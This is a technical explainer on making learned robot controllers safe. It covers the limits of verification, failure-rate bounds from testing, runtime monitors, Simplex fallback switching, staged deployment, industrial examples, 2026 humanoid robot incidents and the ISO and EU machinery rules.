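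Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, compared their reachability tool, CLIPPER, with five others on 12 standard problems with neural-network controllers, all converted to discrete time steps. The safety or goal requirement was true in eight of the problems. CLIPPER proved it in six of those, and no other tool proved it in either of the remaining two.

The two largest systems with a proof each had six state variables. One was a cruise-control problem in which the car ahead brakes suddenly. Its controller has five layers of 20 units, and CLIPPER proved in half a second that the car keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. The other was the attitude control of a rotating body over three seconds. None of the tools certified a quadrotor with 12 state variables or a spacecraft-docking problem with only four, so the number of variables is not the only difficulty.

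A humanoid with 29 joints has at least 70 state variables, counting the position and speed of each joint and of the body. Dividing each variable's range into ten parts gives a million boxes for six variables, a trillion for 12 and 10⁷⁰ for 70. Verifiers divide ranges only where necessary, but the computation still grows steeply with the number of variables. The networks are larger too. The attitude controller has about 9,000 parameters, while the policies in the study of 22 insertion tasks had more than 130,000.

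Other recent work describes similar limits. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) tested its method on a ring of up to eight connected units with one state each, and calls high-dimensional verification an open challenge. The competition that supplied CLIPPER's test problems kept the previous year's benchmarks in 2026, and its organisers say that the very large networks in many real applications still cannot be verified (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026).

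For a humanoid robot, an engineer can verify smaller parts, such as a fallback controller based on a simplified model, but has to rely on testing for the complete policy.

### What a thousand successful runs prove

If a policy fails in a share p of runs, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n runs without a failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

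p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A controller that completes 1,000 independent test runs without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a robot that does 100 runs a day would fail every three or four days on average. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure, or almost a year of continuous testing if each run lasts ten seconds.

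The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that the test conditions match those in use. For the one-state system, a thousand successful runs with one step of delay give the same bound of 0.3%, but the system diverges every time with two steps of delay.

Rare conditions need a separate count. If only 10 of the 1,000 runs took place on a wet floor and all 10 succeeded, the results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% on wet floors. If the robot will spend a tenth of its working time on wet floors, failures there alone could bring the overall failure rate to 2.6%. The engineer can test more often in such conditions, then weight the results by how common each condition is in use.

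The count of successful runs also has to restart whenever the policy changes. If an engineer finds a failure, retrains the policy and repeats only the failed run, the earlier successes came from a different controller.

### Limits and alarms outside the policy

Tests leave some risk, so a machine needs protection that works even when the policy's output is wrong. The simplest kind is a hard limit on torque, speed or temperature, enforced by a separate circuit or program. A *watchdog* timer can bring the machine to a safe state if commands stop arriving. Neither depends on the policy, so retraining cannot weaken them, but someone still has to check that the limits suit the new behaviour.

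A monitor can also check for unfamiliar conditions. It can compare each observation with the range seen in training, which detects a temperature that is too high but not a delay, since each reading may look normal. It can also predict the next state and measure the error. In the one-state system, the predicted state one step after x = 1 is 0.397. If the command is late, the state is 1.1. With sensor noise of 0.05, that error is 14 standard deviations, so the monitor can raise an alarm after a single step.

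With normally distributed noise, an alarm threshold of three standard deviations causes a false alarm about once in 370 steps, or every seven seconds at 50 steps a second. A threshold of five standard deviations causes one about every ten hours, but it misses smaller changes. Requiring several large errors in a row also reduces false alarms, but it delays the response.

### A fallback controller and a rule for switching

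An alarm is useful only if the system can respond to it safely. The *Simplex* design combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simpler controller with a safety proof, and a rule for switching between them. The system can then use a neural network most of the time, and the proof has to cover only the simpler controller and the switching rule.

The Real-DRL system of Mao and colleagues follows this design. Their fallback must keep the machine within its safety limits, use only permitted actions, and return the machine to the inner region by the end of its turn. They criticise earlier versions for assuming that the fallback is always safe. The fallback relies on a physical model, which may be wrong in conditions where the learned policy also fails, such as on ice. Their own fallback updates its design in real time to reduce this problem.

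The fallback controller should therefore tolerate more than the policy it replaces. In the one-state system, a second controller with a gain of 0.703 would not help with a two-step delay. A gain of 0.45 settles the system with a delay of zero, one or two steps.

The switching rule also has to allow for delay. Suppose that the state must stay below 2, actions are limited to between −0.5 and 0.5, and commands take effect two steps late. The learned policy has been pushing upwards as hard as it can. If the state is just below the switching threshold, the policy keeps control for one more step, and two of its commands are still on their way when the fallback takes over. To keep the state from passing 2, the threshold has to be as low as 0.26:

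| Moment | State |
|---|---|
| Just below the threshold, policy still in control | 0.26 |
| Threshold crossed, fallback takes over | 0.78 |
| First late command from the policy arrives | 1.36 |
| Second late command arrives | 2.00 |
| First command from the fallback arrives | 1.85 |

A threshold this low would interrupt the policy often, even when it was doing nothing dangerous. A better monitor stores the commands that have been sent but not yet carried out and uses them to predict the state two steps ahead, so it can switch later when those commands are harmless. It should return control to the policy only when the state is well inside the safe region. Otherwise the two controllers may alternate rapidly, and a proof that covers each of them separately may not cover switching between them.

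### Staged release and learning in service

A policy can first run in *shadow mode*, where it receives real observations and calculates commands while the old controller runs the machine. This reveals crashes, slow calculations and absurd outputs, but it cannot reveal instability because the policy's commands don't affect what it observes next. In the one-state system with a two-step delay, a gain of 0.703 would produce reasonable-looking commands in shadow mode however long the test ran.

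The policy can then take control of one machine, starting with mild tasks as in the move from simulation. If that goes well, the engineer can add machines, keeping the previous policy ready in case of trouble. Expansion needs to be gradual because machines running the same policy share its faults. If a failure rate of 0.3% per run went unnoticed in testing, a fleet of 1,000 robots would have about three failures each time they all completed a run.

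Learning in service adds a further risk because the policy in use is no longer the one that passed the tests. An update can also lower the cost while reducing the margin. Suppose the one-state system starts with a gain of 0.45 and no delay, and learning raises the gain to 0.703. The measured cost falls by 15%, but it does not reflect the drop in tolerable delay from 2.7 steps to 1.6.

It is safer to train a separate copy of the policy on data collected in service than to update the policy while it is in control. Gao and colleagues say that new weights require validation before release, and they treat release and activation on a robot as separate steps. If the policy has to learn while in control, as in Real-DRL, the machine's safety depends on the fallback and the switching rule.

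### Cooling plants and balloons

In 2018, Google gave a learning system control of the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use, so the system was closer to model-based control than to PPO or SAC. DeepMind, which developed it with Google, reported average energy savings of about 30%, up from 12% when the system started some months earlier.

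The safeguards were similar to those above. The system discarded actions with low-confidence predictions. It checked the rest against safety limits, and the local control system checked them again. Operators could switch from AI control back to the conventional rules at any time. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes later trials at two commercial sites, with smaller savings of about 9% and 13%.

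Balloon navigation is a clearer case of model-free learning. Loon, a company owned by Alphabet, provided internet access from high-altitude balloons, which it steered by moving them up or down into winds that blew the right way. *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (2020), by Bellemare and colleagues, describes a steering policy trained in simulation. In a 39-day test over the Pacific, balloons using the policy stayed within 50 km of their target 79% of the time, compared with 72% for Loon's earlier controller. In Google's public simulator of the balloons, separate rules override the policy when altitude, internal pressure or battery charge approaches a limit.

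Both systems change slowly, so a monitor or a person has minutes to respond to a bad decision. When a humanoid robot starts to fall, they have less than a second. Good results in a cooling plant are therefore weak evidence that similar safeguards would be enough for a walking robot.

### Incidents with humanoid robots in 2026

*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reported in June 2026 that engineers said the robot had been working "as intended". *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026) describes the kick as an accident during a martial-arts show in China that ended well. If the engineers were right, better balance or tracking would not have helped, because a robot that kicks accurately will hit anyone in the way. Keeping the audience at a distance would have prevented the accident.

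In August, a robot training in China for a competition hit a wall, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks, according to Landymore's *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (2026). On 22 October, the Unitree H2-X fell after a failed side flip at an event in Hangzhou and lost part of a leg, one day after the company unveiled it. Unitree, which intends the robot for security and rescue work, had not commented three days later, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026).

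The causes of the two falls are not established, and it is unclear whether a learned policy was in control in any of the three incidents. A robot should continuously record its observations, commands and motor currents so that the cause of a fall can be traced.

### Robot standards and EU rules

ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots, and new editions of its two parts were published in February 2025. It requires a risk assessment and protective functions, such as emergency stops and speed limits, that meet set levels of reliability. Cutting the power is a sensible emergency response for an arm bolted to the floor, but a balancing robot falls over when its motors stop. In 2025 ISO was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay upright.

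The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers machines whose behaviour changes through learning. Their control systems must keep them within their defined task and range of movement, and it must be possible to correct the machines at any time. If software performs a safety function, the machine must record data on its safety decisions and keep the data for a year.

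The regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components whose self-evolving behaviour comes from machine learning. Manufacturers therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to leave safety functions to a conventional component outside the policy. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds duties such as risk management, logging and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, but those duties do not apply yet.
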